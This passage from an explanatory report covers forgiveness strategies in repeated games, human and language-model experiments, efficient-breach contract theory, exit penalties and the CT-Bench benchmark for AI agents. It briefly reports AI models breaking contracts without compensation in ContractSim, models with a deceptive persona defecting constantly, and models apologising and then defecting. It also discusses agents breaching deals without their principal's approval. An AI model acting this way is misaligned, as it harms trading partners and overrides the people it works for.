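The conditional complier in ContractSim never forgives a failure, and neither does the buyer in the earlier example of repeated orders. Suppose the seller is honest but its van breaks down before 3 percent of deliveries. A buyer who never forgives will end the relationship after about 33 deliveries on average, and the two sides lose a surplus of 40 on every delivery that would have followed. But if the buyer accepts every excuse, the seller has a reason to invent excuses.

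### How one error spreads

Economists study this problem by adding errors to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, which *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses to test recent models, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always earns more in the current round, but two players who keep defecting earn much less than two who keep cooperating. An error flips a player's intended move, and the other player sees only the resulting move.

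The best-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose a buyer and a seller both play it, and the seller's van breaks down in round 2.

| Round | Buyer | Seller | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Both start by cooperating |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | The van breaks down |
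| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies the other's move in round 2 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Each copies the other's move in round 3 |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Each copies the other's move in round 4 |

The two now take turns punishing each other, and each earns an average of 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another error can end this. If the buyer cooperates by mistake in round 5, both go back to cooperating, but if the seller defects by mistake, both defect until the next error. In a long enough game, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, however rare errors are. Their average payoff is then (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if each chose every move by tossing a coin.

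### Three ways to stop the retaliation

Generous tit-for-tat forgives a defection with some probability g. Too little forgiveness prolongs the feud, and too much makes defecting profitable. To find the limit, call the four payoffs T = 5 (defecting alone), R = 3 (both cooperate), P = 1 (both defect) and S = 0 (cooperating alone). A player who defects once gains T − R = 2. If it then goes back to cooperating, the other player retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs it R − S = 3. Ignoring discounting, a single defection doesn't pay if

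T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), which means g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

A player who defects in every round gets T when the other forgives and P when it doesn't. That doesn't pay if

gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, which means g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

Both conditions must hold, so a player can safely forgive at most 1/3 of defections, the smaller of the two values. After an error, two players who forgive this often will retaliate twice on average before one of them forgives. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* includes games against a version that forgives only 10 percent of defections. Two such players would retaliate nine times on average.

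The same calculation applies to the delivery example if payment and delivery are simultaneous. The seller saves 60 by not delivering and loses 80 if the buyer withholds the next payment. The buyer can therefore forgive at most 1 − 60/80, or a quarter, of failures. At a price of 62 the limit is about 3 percent, so a buyer who has bargained the price down close to the seller's cost can forgive almost no failures, even honest accidents.

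Under contrite tit-for-tat, a player that fails by mistake accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating. In the example, the seller delivers in round 4 despite the missed payment in round 3. The buyer pays in round 4 because the seller delivered in round 3, and the retaliation ends. This is faster than random forgiveness, but it only works if both sides agree on who failed. If the goods arrived on time but the buyer's software recorded them as late, the seller sees the missed payment as undeserved and retaliates.

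Another option is to wait for two failures in a row before responding, a strategy called tit-for-two-tats. An isolated error then draws no retaliation. But a partner can also defect every other round without ever facing retaliation, averaging 4 a round while the patient player averages 1.5.

### What people do when moves can go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's move. After each round, there was a 7/8 chance that the game would continue with the same partner. In the main versions, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players were told when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

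Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the version. When it gave only 3, no strategy could sustain cooperation among self-interested players, and people cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. In the other versions they cooperated in 49 to 61 percent. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with only 42 percent in a version without errors where cooperating gave the partner 8 points. Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

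Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated how many people used each strategy and simulated how much each would earn against the others. The table shows the main strategies in games where cooperating gave the partner 8 points and one move in eight went wrong.

| Strategy | Share of players (%) | Expected points per relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Defect after two defections in a row (tit-for-two-tats) | 20 | 29.7 |
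| The same, but punish for two rounds | 12 | 29.6 |
| Defect after three defections in a row | 9 | 29.6 |
| Defect forever after three bad rounds in a row | 11 | 29.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 29.0 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 28.1 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 4 | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23 | 21.0 |

The exact form of forgiveness mattered surprisingly little here. Tit-for-tat earned only about 2 percent less than the best strategy in use, partly because many partners were patient enough to prevent a feud. But people who never forgave earned about 19 percent less than the best strategy, and did worse than even those who cooperated unconditionally.

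Forgiveness was worth less when there was less to gain from cooperating. When cooperating gave the partner 4 points, the best strategy in use was to tolerate one bad round but stop cooperating for good after two in a row; when it gave only 3, the best was to defect from the start. A buyer's agent should therefore not be equally patient with every supplier.

Patience was also slightly exploitable. A player who defected first and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned a fraction of a percent more than anyone in the table, but nobody seems to have tried it. Fudenberg and colleagues also did not find anyone using win-stay, lose-shift, which evolutionary theorists favour. This strategy cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round, so it recovers from an error after one round of mutual defection.

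The patience seems to have been mostly strategic, since people who gave away more money in a later dictator game had been no more likely to overlook a first defection. An agent that feels no sympathy would have the same reason to be patient, provided it expects enough future business. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records one attempt to replicate the result, in 2016, and counts it as successful. An error rate of one in eight is high for most trade, but with a rate of one in sixteen people were if anything more patient, overlooking 77 percent of first defections.

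### From GPT-4 to newer models

Early results for language models were very different. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had several models play ten rounds against each other and against simple programs. Each player got 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got nothing. When one program defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others, GPT-4, a model from 2023, cooperated in the first round and defected in every later one.

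GPT-4's lack of forgiveness left the two players with 100 points in total instead of 154, but it was not necessarily a mistake. GPT-4 itself earned 90 points, whereas forgiving at once would have earned it 72. It also knew that the game would last ten rounds, and game theory predicts that selfish players will defect in every round of such a game. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected from the start.

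GPT-4 started cooperating again after a defection when Akata and colleagues told it in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes. They took the idea from research on people, who also forgive more when they know that errors happen. They also prompted the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. In games against 195 people, this slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not noticeably change the people's scores.

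Some models of that period were less harsh. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, and were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, between August and October 2026. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had gone, for example that one copy had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy could then apologise before seeing the other's message and choosing its next move. The table covers cases where one copy had defected alone and then apologised.

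| Model | Defector cooperates next (%) | Victim cooperates next (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 |

All four gave a defector another chance at least some of the time, but the comparison with GPT-4 is loose because GPT-4 received no apology and knew when its game would end. The differences between the new models are large enough to matter in practice. A seller's agent that makes one slip would recover far more often with a partner like Claude than with one like Mistral.

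An apology was also a better sign of cooperation from some models than from others. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73 percent of the time if it had apologised and 41 percent if it hadn't. After both copies had defected, Mistral cooperated 49 percent of the time if it had apologised and 94 percent if it hadn't. Mistral even apologised when it was the victim. In each of 30 trials where the copies knew nothing about earlier rounds, both apologised and then defected.

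In a further experiment, a model that apologised could also offer compensation by taking on part of the other's penalty. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after defecting while the other cooperated, but not when Claude or Mistral did. The models chose whether to apologise and offer compensation, so Ufeoshi and colleagues do not conclude that either caused the cooperation. The prompts also said that the defector had chosen to defect, so none of this tests whether a model can tell an accident from cheating.

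### Judging the partner instead of the last move

Tit-for-tat and its variants react to recent moves. People usually also ask what kind of partner they are dealing with, and may excuse in an old supplier what they would not excuse in a new one. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a program that works this way, the Bayesian Reciprocator. With a single partner, it chooses the action that maximises

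U = own payoff + b × partner's payoff,

where b is the probability it assigns to the partner's having the same preferences, that is, to the partner's also valuing others to the extent that they seem to reciprocate. If b is close to 1, the program cares about the partner's payoff almost as much as its own. If b is close to 0, it looks after itself.

The program starts with b at 1/2 and spreads the remaining probability over alternatives, such as a selfish partner or one who always helps. After each move, it calculates how likely each type would be to make that move, allowing for errors, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

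For example, suppose helping lowers the program's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. The program helps if 3b is more than 1, where b is the probability that the partner reciprocates. Suppose also that one move in twenty goes wrong, and that the partner is selfish with probability 1/4 and an unconditional helper with probability 1/4. If the partner fails to help on its first move, b drops from 50 to about 9 percent and the program stops helping. If the partner helps three times before it fails, b is still about 67 percent and the program keeps helping, because a selfish partner is very unlikely to have helped three times by mistake.

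The program also estimates what the partner thinks of it. If the program has just refused to help, the partner's refusal in return may be a fair response, so the program treats it as weaker evidence of selfishness. Contrite tit-for-tat uses a fixed rule to make a similar distinction.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where higher-earning strategies spread through a population. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it beat tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift and several others under most conditions. Cooperation among the older strategies broke down once more than about a tenth of moves went wrong, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that error rate. It also works in games where the costs and benefits change every time, so it suits trade better than a strategy limited to two moves.

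The program handles false information less well than failed actions. When players met only once and relied on watching each other's dealings, it tolerated many failed actions, but selfish players took over once observers misperceived about 7.5 percent of what they saw. A buyer that relies on other buyers' delivery records faces the same risk if those records contain errors.

A more serious limitation is that the selfish players in the simulations took the highest payoff available in each round, so the program could identify them quickly. A clever selfish seller would deliver reliably for months, then take payment for one very large order and not deliver it. By then b would be high, and the program would treat the failure as bad luck. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the program's behaviour without adopting it. That is plausible over many similar exchanges, but much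 less so if one order is worth more than all the others together.

### Ask, wait, respond, leave

When a partner fails to perform, careful businesses ask what happened, allow time to put it right, respond in proportion if that doesn't help, and end the relationship if the failures continue. The results above fit the same sequence for AI agents, but nobody has tested the whole sequence with them, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

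Some direct evidence supports asking. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) had language models play games in which moves could go wrong. Without messages, models with a neutral persona retaliated harshly. After both sides defected, they returned to cooperation 9 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when the players could write to each other. Messages helped because the neutral players used them to share information about what they would do next. Models with a deceptive persona defected almost constantly whether or not they could send messages. An agent should therefore ask for something it can check, such as the van's repair bill or a new delivery time, and give little weight to the apology itself.

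The evidence for allowing time to repair a failure is only indirect. The patient people in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues overlooked a failure, but their partners had no way to correct it. The idea comes from human practice, such as the United Nations convention on international sales, which lets a buyer set a reasonable extra period for delivery and cancel if the seller misses that too. Agents have good reason to copy this. A seller with a broken van will usually use the extra time to deliver, while one that never meant to deliver gains only a few days. The buyer should still make no further payments in the meantime. In ContractSim, Claude lost money by continuing to pay suppliers that had stopped delivering.

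The case for limiting how long a response lasts is stronger. The theory behind generous tit-for-tat shows why some retaliation is necessary, and the earnings in the table show how much players lose by retaliating forever. But players in these games could only cooperate or defect, so the experiments didn't test how severe a response should be. A reasonable guide to severity is what the seller could have gained by failing on purpose. If the seller has kept the buyer's 80 without delivering, the buyer would have to withhold three orders to cancel the gain of 60, so asking for the money back is quicker and wastes less. If the seller saved only 5 by delivering a day late, withholding even one order would be excessive, and a small deduction from the next payment would be enough.

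Experiments with people support ending the relationship. In the labour markets of Brown and colleagues, firms dropped lazy workers, and effort was high. When to leave depends on how often honest partners fail. Suppose honest sellers miss 3 percent of deliveries, dishonest ones miss half, and the buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that this seller is dishonest. After one missed delivery, the probability of dishonesty rises to about 47 percent. After two in a row, it is about 94 percent. The buyer therefore has good reason to wait for a second failure, but little reason to wait for a fifth. This calculation assumes the two failures are independent. If the same broken van caused both, the second adds little evidence of dishonesty, and the buyer can only find that out by asking.

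AI agents can make it easier for sellers to abuse forgiveness. If thousands of buyers' agents run on the same model and all excuse a first failure, a seller can fail each buyer once without any of them noticing anything unusual. Buyers could prevent this by pooling their records, so that they can see when a seller's first failure with one buyer is its fiftieth overall, but a false report would then damage an honest seller's reputation with all of them.

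## Contracts that set a price for backing out

A seller can also back out openly and offer to pay for the harm. Suppose the contract price is 80, due on delivery, and the seller's cost rises from 60 to 120 before delivery. The goods are still worth only 100 to the buyer, so delivering them would waste 20. According to the theory of efficient breach, the seller should break the contract and compensate the buyer. Critics reply that the seller promised delivery, and that money is no substitute.

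### Damages equal to the buyer's loss

The usual legal remedy for breach is expectation damages, a payment that leaves the victim as well off as performance would have. Here the buyer would have received goods worth 100 for 80, so the seller owes 20. If the buyer had paid in advance, the seller would also have to return the 80. At a cost of c, the seller earns 80 − c by delivering and −20 by breaching, so it delivers if

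80 − c ≥ −20, which means c ≤ 100.

With a price of 80 and damages of 20, the seller does better by delivering as long as its cost is below 100, which is what delivery is worth to the buyer. At a cost of 120, it would lose 40 by delivering, so it pays the 20 instead. At a cost of 90, it would lose only 10, so it delivers, creating a surplus of 100 − 90 = 10. If it owed no damages, it would breach at 90 to avoid the loss, and that surplus would be lost.

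The same reasoning covers better offers, as Klass (2014) explains in *Efficient Breach*. Suppose the cost is still 60, the seller can make only one delivery, and a second buyer offers 110. The seller can take the offer, pay 20 in damages and keep 30, which is more than the 20 it would earn from the first buyer. If the second buyer offers only 90, the seller would keep just 10, so it delivers as agreed. That is the right result, because the first buyer values the goods at 100 and an offer of 90 doesn't show that the second buyer values them more.

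Other levels of damages lead to mistakes. A seller that owed 40 in damages for backing out would deliver even if delivery cost 115, which wastes 15. Klass notes that few economists still defend the theory in this simple form. Later work accounts for other factors, such as the remedy's effect on the price the parties agree on.

### Exit penalties for automated negotiators

Setting expectation damages requires someone to work out the buyer's loss after the breach. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed a simpler arrangement for software that negotiates. The contract sets a penalty for each side, and either side can leave by paying its penalty to the other, without giving a reason.

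A fixed penalty for leaving is easier to write into a contract than a clause for every event that might make a party want to leave, because those events can also occur in combination. It also avoids the problem that a party could lie about an event only it can observe. The penalty saves computation too, since an agent can bid on a rough estimate, calculate properly only if it wins, and leave if the job turns out to be bad.

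The parties first agree on a price and two penalties, knowing only how likely various outside offers are. Each then privately learns its own best outside offer and decides whether to leave. In one version, the seller decides first and the buyer sees that decision before making its own.

In Sandholm and Lesser's main example, a buyer needs one job done and a seller has time for one job. The buyer's best outside price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so it averages 50. The seller's best outside offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 110, so it averages 55. No binding price suits both, because the buyer won't commit to paying more than 50 and the seller won't commit to accepting less than 55. But they can agree on a price of 52.5 if the buyer can back out by paying a penalty of 30 and the seller by paying a penalty of 20.

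If the seller has stayed, the buyer leaves if its outside price plus 30 is below 52.5. It therefore needs an outside price below 22.5, which it has 22.5 percent of the time. A seller that ignored the buyer's options would leave for any offer x above 72.5, since x − 20 would then exceed 52.5. But a seller that waits may find that the buyer leaves first, in which case the seller is free to take its outside offer and also collects 30. It should therefore leave only if

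x − 20 > 0.225 × (x + 30) + 0.775 × 52.5,

or when x is above about 87.

With an outside offer of 80, for example, the seller would get 60 by leaving and about 65 on average by waiting, so it waits. Waiting can be wasteful. If the buyer's best outside price is 40, the buyer stays too, and the seller turns down 80 from someone else to do a job for 52.5 that the buyer could have had done for 40. Together they would have been 40 better off if they had parted.

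The buyer and seller both still gain from the contract on average. The buyer expects to pay about 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller expects to earn about 61.7 instead of 55. When both must decide at the same time whether to back out, each has a reason to hold off in case the other does. Sandholm and Lesser show that contracts with suitable penalties can still benefit both.

They also prove, by constructing one, that a contract with exit penalties can improve on a binding contract that both sides would accept. In the delivery example, suppose the binding price is 80. If this buyer left, the seller could sell the delivery elsewhere for 76 on average. The buyer has a one-in-four chance of finding another seller who charges 56, and otherwise finds nothing below 80.

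Another contract raises the price to 82, lets the buyer leave for a penalty of 6, and sets the seller's penalty so high that it never leaves. The seller gets 82 if the buyer stays and an average of 76 + 6 = 82 if the buyer leaves, so it gains 2 either way. The buyer pays 82 three times in four and 56 + 6 = 62 the rest of the time, an average of 77, so it gains 3.

The gain comes from cases where the buyer leaves. The buyer then pays the other seller 56, and the original seller earns 76 elsewhere, a difference of 20. In general, let p be the probability that the buyer leaves and g the average difference when it does. Raising the price by any amount between 0 and p × g, and setting the buyer's penalty to match, makes both sides better off. In the example, p × g is 20/4 = 5. The proof requires some chance that the buyer will find a price below the seller's average outside offer. It also requires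 an upper limit on the seller's outside offers, so that a high enough penalty always keeps the seller in the contract. A mirror-image version lets only the seller leave.

The buyer's penalty of 6 also equals the seller's average loss when the buyer leaves (82 − 76). It is a form of expectation damages that the parties estimate in advance.

The model assumes that both sides know the probabilities, that their outside offers are independent, and that they care only about average outcomes. The penalties also have to be moderate. In the first example, if the buyer can never profitably leave, both sides gain only if the seller's penalty is between 2.5 and about 34. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) adds two legal difficulties. The penalty clauses may not cover everything that happens, and a party may use legal doctrines to escape a penalty that has no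 basis in the law.

### What the seller promised

In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the duty to keep a contract as only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. On this view, a seller that pays the 20 has done everything the contract required. The philosopher Charles Fried regards keeping a promise as "an end in itself", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law*. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a contract creates a moral obligation to perform as well as a legal one, and that the law encourages people to violate the moral obligation by letting them pay their way out of the legal one.

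The economist Steven Shavell defends efficient breach in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* (2005). As Parisi, Porat and Bix (2024) summarize his argument in *Opportunistic Breach of Contract*, contracts are incomplete promises, and the parties would usually have chosen expectation damages if they had discussed the matter. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the seller's cost will rise to 120. If it does, a seller that must deliver loses 40, but one that may pay damages instead loses only 20. The right to pay damages saves the seller 2 on average, while the buyer gains 20 in either case. If the seller lowered the price by 1 in return for this right, both would be better off.

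Shiffrin replies in *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?* that Shavell doesn't justify relying on a hypothetical agreement, and that he also applies the idea incorrectly. A hypothetical agreement is easier to defend when a contract doesn't cover an event, as the pea contract didn't cover hurricanes, than when it explicitly requires the seller to deliver. Shavell's argument also depends on full compensation, and he accepts that breach can be immoral if the victim gets less.

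People who take promises seriously also disagree about damages. *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, a response to Shiffrin, disputes her claim that the law departs from the morality of promising by making damages the standard remedy. Expectation damages, after all, give the buyer the value of what the seller promised, not just a refund of what the buyer has spent.

Much of this dispute disappears if the contract sets a price for backing out. A seller that promised to deliver or pay 20 keeps its promise by paying 20. People seem to distinguish this from breaking a promise. In *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (2010), the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan asked participants how much money it would take for them to break a hypothetical contract. They were more willing to break it if the contract stated the damages than if "the law of contracts" determined them.

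### How people judge a deliberate breach

Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009), in *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, used online questionnaires to study how people judge breach. Participants wanted to punish a contractor more harshly for breaching to earn more money than for breaching to avoid a loss. They were less punitive when the contractor tried to negotiate damages before breaching than when the breach had already happened.

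In *Breach Is For Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010), participants who chose the damages themselves awarded 2.19 times the expectation value on average. Even if the contractor paid the damages they had chosen, they rated the breach above 5 on a scale where 4 meant "somewhat immoral" and 7 "extremely immoral". Three quarters thought the contractor should do the work rather than pay, and two thirds thought a court should order the contractor to do so. In the delivery example, damages of 2.19 times 20 would be about 44. The seller would lose only 40 by delivering at a cost of 120, so it would deliver rather than pay the damages, and the two sides together would be 20 worse off than if it had backed out.

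Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron also compared breach with accidental harm. In one case, a contractor abandoned a home renovation for a better-paid job, and in the other, a neighbour negligently caused a gas leak that kept the contractor from working. The homeowner's loss was the same, but participants mostly made the neighbour pay just enough to cover it, while they wanted to punish the contractor. The reason is somewhat unclear, because the contractor both broke a promise and acted on purpose, while the neighbour did neither. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman argue that breach angers people most when they entered the deal voluntarily and the other side deliberately profits at their expense.

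In *Morality, Compensation, and the Contractual Obligation*, however, most participants judged a breach "not immoral" if the victim received full compensation, whatever the motive for the breach. Participants in the 2009 study may have doubted that money could fully make up for an unfinished home, even when they chose the amount, which would make the two results easier to reconcile.

People also vary in what they do when money is at stake. *Demand for Breach* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2014) describes a game in which one player gave up a small sum so that a second player received $12, which the second had promised to split equally. The second player then learned of another task, which cost $10 to enter and paid between $11 and $30. Entering it left the first player with $2 instead of $6. About 19 percent of the second players were willing to break the deal for any profit, and about 28 percent refused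 even the highest payout. The rest would break it only if the payout was high enough. The game shows how people weigh profit against a promise, but because the first players lost money, it can't show whether full compensation would have removed the second players' reluctance.

Parisi and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Bigoni and co-authors in which one party needed the other's consent to cancel a contract. Cancelling always produced the same total gain, but people were more willing to negotiate with a partner trying to avoid a loss than with one pursuing a profit, and they obtained a larger share of the gain from partners pursuing a profit. Some pairs failed to cancel even though both could have gained.

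American law has moved slightly towards this view of motives. Since 2011, an influential summary of the law has supported making a party that deliberately breaches a contract hand over its profit from the breach. A seller that abandoned the first buyer for an offer of 110 would then owe the extra 30 and gain nothing from breaching. Parisi and colleagues defend this partly on economic grounds, including that it discourages sellers from searching for profitable breaches. An AI agent could search continuously across all its contracts at little cost, so buyers might come to doubt any promise that lacked this protection.

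### When the compensation falls short

The argument for efficient breach assumes that the seller pays for the buyer's full loss, but courts often can't measure that loss accurately. Suppose the price is 80 and the delivery is worth 100 to the buyer, who can prove only 90. Damages are then 10, so the seller breaches whenever its cost is above 90. If its cost is 95, the breach forgoes a gain of 5. Damages can be lower still because a buyer generally can't recover losses that it could have avoided or that the seller couldn't have foreseen.

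The buyer may also never collect the damages. If r is the probability that the buyer collects, the seller expects to pay 20r for breaching and delivers only if its cost is at most 80 + 20r. With r at one half, the limit is again 90. Doubling the damages to 40 would restore the right incentive only if buyers still collected half the time. When a claim for 20 costs more than 20 to pursue, most buyers will drop it, and a seller that expects this will breach at any cost above 80. The models in ContractSim that broke contracts when it suited them, as Sajja and colleagues put it, paid no compensation, so the theory of efficient breach does not justify those breaches.

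One remedy is to set money aside in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) suggests comparing payment instructions with the payment service's records and refunding the victim from reserved funds if they don't match. This works only for failures that show up in records. Exit penalties should be easier to handle this way, because the only fact to check is whether the seller gave notice that it was leaving. If the seller had deposited 20 when it signed, the buyer would not need to prove a loss or pursue the seller for payment.

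Even a seller that pays in full and on time for backing out may not regain the buyer's trust. In the earlier example of repeated orders, a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 expected future profits worth 180. If delivery costs 120, breaching saves the seller 20 today but loses it the 180 if the buyer never orders again. The seller will therefore deliver at a loss to keep the customer, and the pair will waste 20.

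The seller can avoid this by first asking the buyer to release it from the contract. As with the peas after the hurricane, both sides gain if the seller pays for the release, in this case any amount between 20 and 40. The seller should ask before it breaches, since people in the questionnaires were less punitive at that stage. But a buyer may refuse out of anger or hold out for nearly 40, and the failed negotiations in Bigoni's experiment suggest that people sometimes reject deals that would benefit both sides.

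### What the agent should do, and whom it should ask

The two views often lead to the same action. The table shows what the seller's agent should do under each view, assuming full compensation and a single deal.

| Situation | Efficient breach | A duty to perform |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises to 90 | Deliver | Deliver |
| Cost rises to 120 | Pay 20 | Ask to be released, and deliver if the buyer refuses |
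| A second buyer offers 110 | Sell to the second buyer and pay the first 20 | Deliver to the first buyer unless it agrees to a release |
| Cost rises to 120 and the contract lets the seller leave for 20 | Pay 20 | Pay 20 |

Defenders of the duty to perform accept some excuses, such as events that make delivery impracticable. But under the American rules that Parisi and colleagues cite, a party isn't excused merely because the contract has become unprofitable.

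An agent may still need to ask its principal before breaching a contract, even if efficient breach is sometimes right. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes training agents to be loyal to their principals except where that would violate the law. This doesn't settle whether an agent may breach and pay, because Holmes and Shiffrin disagree about whether a seller that does so has respected its legal duty. A loyal agent that followed Holmes's view would breach whenever doing so saved its principal money.

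An agent should ask its principal before deliberately breaching a contract, because the principal may not want to breach. In Wilkinson-Ryan's game, some people would break a deal for any profit and others would not break it even for the largest profit on offer, so an agent can't infer its principal's view from an instruction to keep costs down. The principal also pays the damages and loses the customer, and it may know things about the relationship that the agent doesn't.

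Using an exit clause is different because it is part of carrying out the contract. The principal could, for example, let its agent exit on its own for a penalty of up to 20 and require approval above that. The principal should also say what the agent should do if it asks for approval and gets no answer before Friday. Without such an instruction, the agent could ask the buyer for a few more days. If the buyer refuses and the principal still can't be reached, delivering is usually safer, at least when the loss is modest, because the principal agreed to deliver and hasn't authorized a breach.

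## CT-Bench: contracts that are enforced automatically

An exit penalty protects the buyer only if the seller pays it. A program can ensure this by carrying out the contract itself, moving money or goods when the agreed conditions are met. Researchers have tried this with programs that learn by trial and error, and with language models that negotiate their own terms.

### Contracts that change the reward

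In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. When several programs learn side by side and each pursues its own reward, they often learn to defect. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024), in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, let such programs agree in advance to transfer reward to each other depending on what they do. If agent i would normally receive the reward r_i(s, a) when the agents take actions a in situation s, then under a contract it receives

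r_i(s, a) + t_i(s, a),

where t_i is the transfer to agent i. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract moves reward around without creating or destroying any. It takes effect only if the agents accept it.

The prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of repeated dealings shows how this works. Suppose the players sign a contract under which a lone defector hands 2.5 of its 5 to the other. Your payoffs are then:

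| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| You defect | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now earns a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Any transfer above 2 has this effect, because a player gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. If both players understand the contract, neither defects, so neither transfers the 2.5.

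Haupt and colleagues prove more generally that if all agents can see the whole situation and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

The reasoning is easiest to follow in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the work, where one agent proposes a contract and the others can only accept or refuse. In the example, each player gets 1 without a contract, so the responder accepts any contract that leaves it with at least 1. The largest possible total is 6, so the proposer can keep 5. To do this, it proposes that the responder hand over 2 when both cooperate, and raises the transfer for defecting alone to 4.5 so that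 the responder still prefers to cooperate. The proposer never offers a contract with a smaller total because it would keep less.

The theorem's cooperative outcome thus gives the proposer the whole gain. This is the selfish solution of the ultimatum game, and a person offered such a contract might well refuse it. The theorem also requires that the contract can respond to every relevant deviation, so it does not cover the hidden carelessness that Huang and colleagues describe. For agents that see only part of the situation, Haupt and colleagues show that a richer set of contracts leads to higher total reward, but not that the reward reaches the maximum. A richer set also makes learning harder, because the agents have more contracts to try. Haupt and colleagues developed a training method to help with this and tested it in simple one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a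 shared resource.

Agents in this model cannot break a contract. An agent may still defect, but the transfer then happens automatically. The researchers also designed the contracts, and as Wyse and colleagues point out, the agents bargained only over a number in a fixed template. Language models can write the terms themselves. In *CoopEval* (2026), which compares several ways of sustaining cooperation, each model proposes a contract and the group votes on the proposals. The agents therefore also have to find a good contract, and they may fail to.

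### A game about needing each other's chips

CT-Bench, a test that Wyse and colleagues published in July 2026, has language models write contracts and act under them. It is based on Colored Trails, a board game that Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making*. Players cross a board of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. A player without the right chip has to get one from another player.

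In the original experiments, players could agree on a swap and then not send the chips. Game theory predicts that selfish players will exchange nothing under these conditions. But when groups of four students played on a board where everyone needed somebody else's chips, about 2.5 reached the goal on average. When other students from the same university wrote programs to play the game, only 1.2 of four did. On a second board, one player could reach the goal alone. Of the people in that position, 81 percent both gave and received chips, while 81 percent of the programs took part in no exchange. The programs were more selfish than the human players and earned less, but only 11 programs worked well enough to use, so this is weak evidence about how people design agents in general.

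Gal, Grosz and colleagues later built an agent that tracked its partner's reliability (*Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, 2010). It started by keeping its agreements, and usually stopped sending chips to a partner that didn't keep theirs. The researchers measured reliability as the share of the promised score that a player's chips made possible for the other side. People playing each other averaged 0.49, and the agent playing people averaged 0.81. When both sides needed help, the agent reached the goal in 90 percent of games and people in 67 percent. The agent's score rose with its reliability, but keeping promises may not have caused the higher scores, because the agent was also more reliable when it had a better partner.

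CT-Bench reduces the game to two players, Red and Blue, on a board of four by four squares. Both start in the top left corner and try to reach the bottom right. Those two squares are green. Half of the rest are red and half are blue. Each player has two green chips and 14 chips of its own colour. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't reach it scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves. If both players take a route of that length, they have 20 chips left between them and score 2 × 20 + 20 × 5 = 140. Wyse and colleagues report the joint reward as a fraction of this maximum.

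On 20 of the 80 boards, each player can finish alone. On another 20, which the researchers call mutually dependent, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

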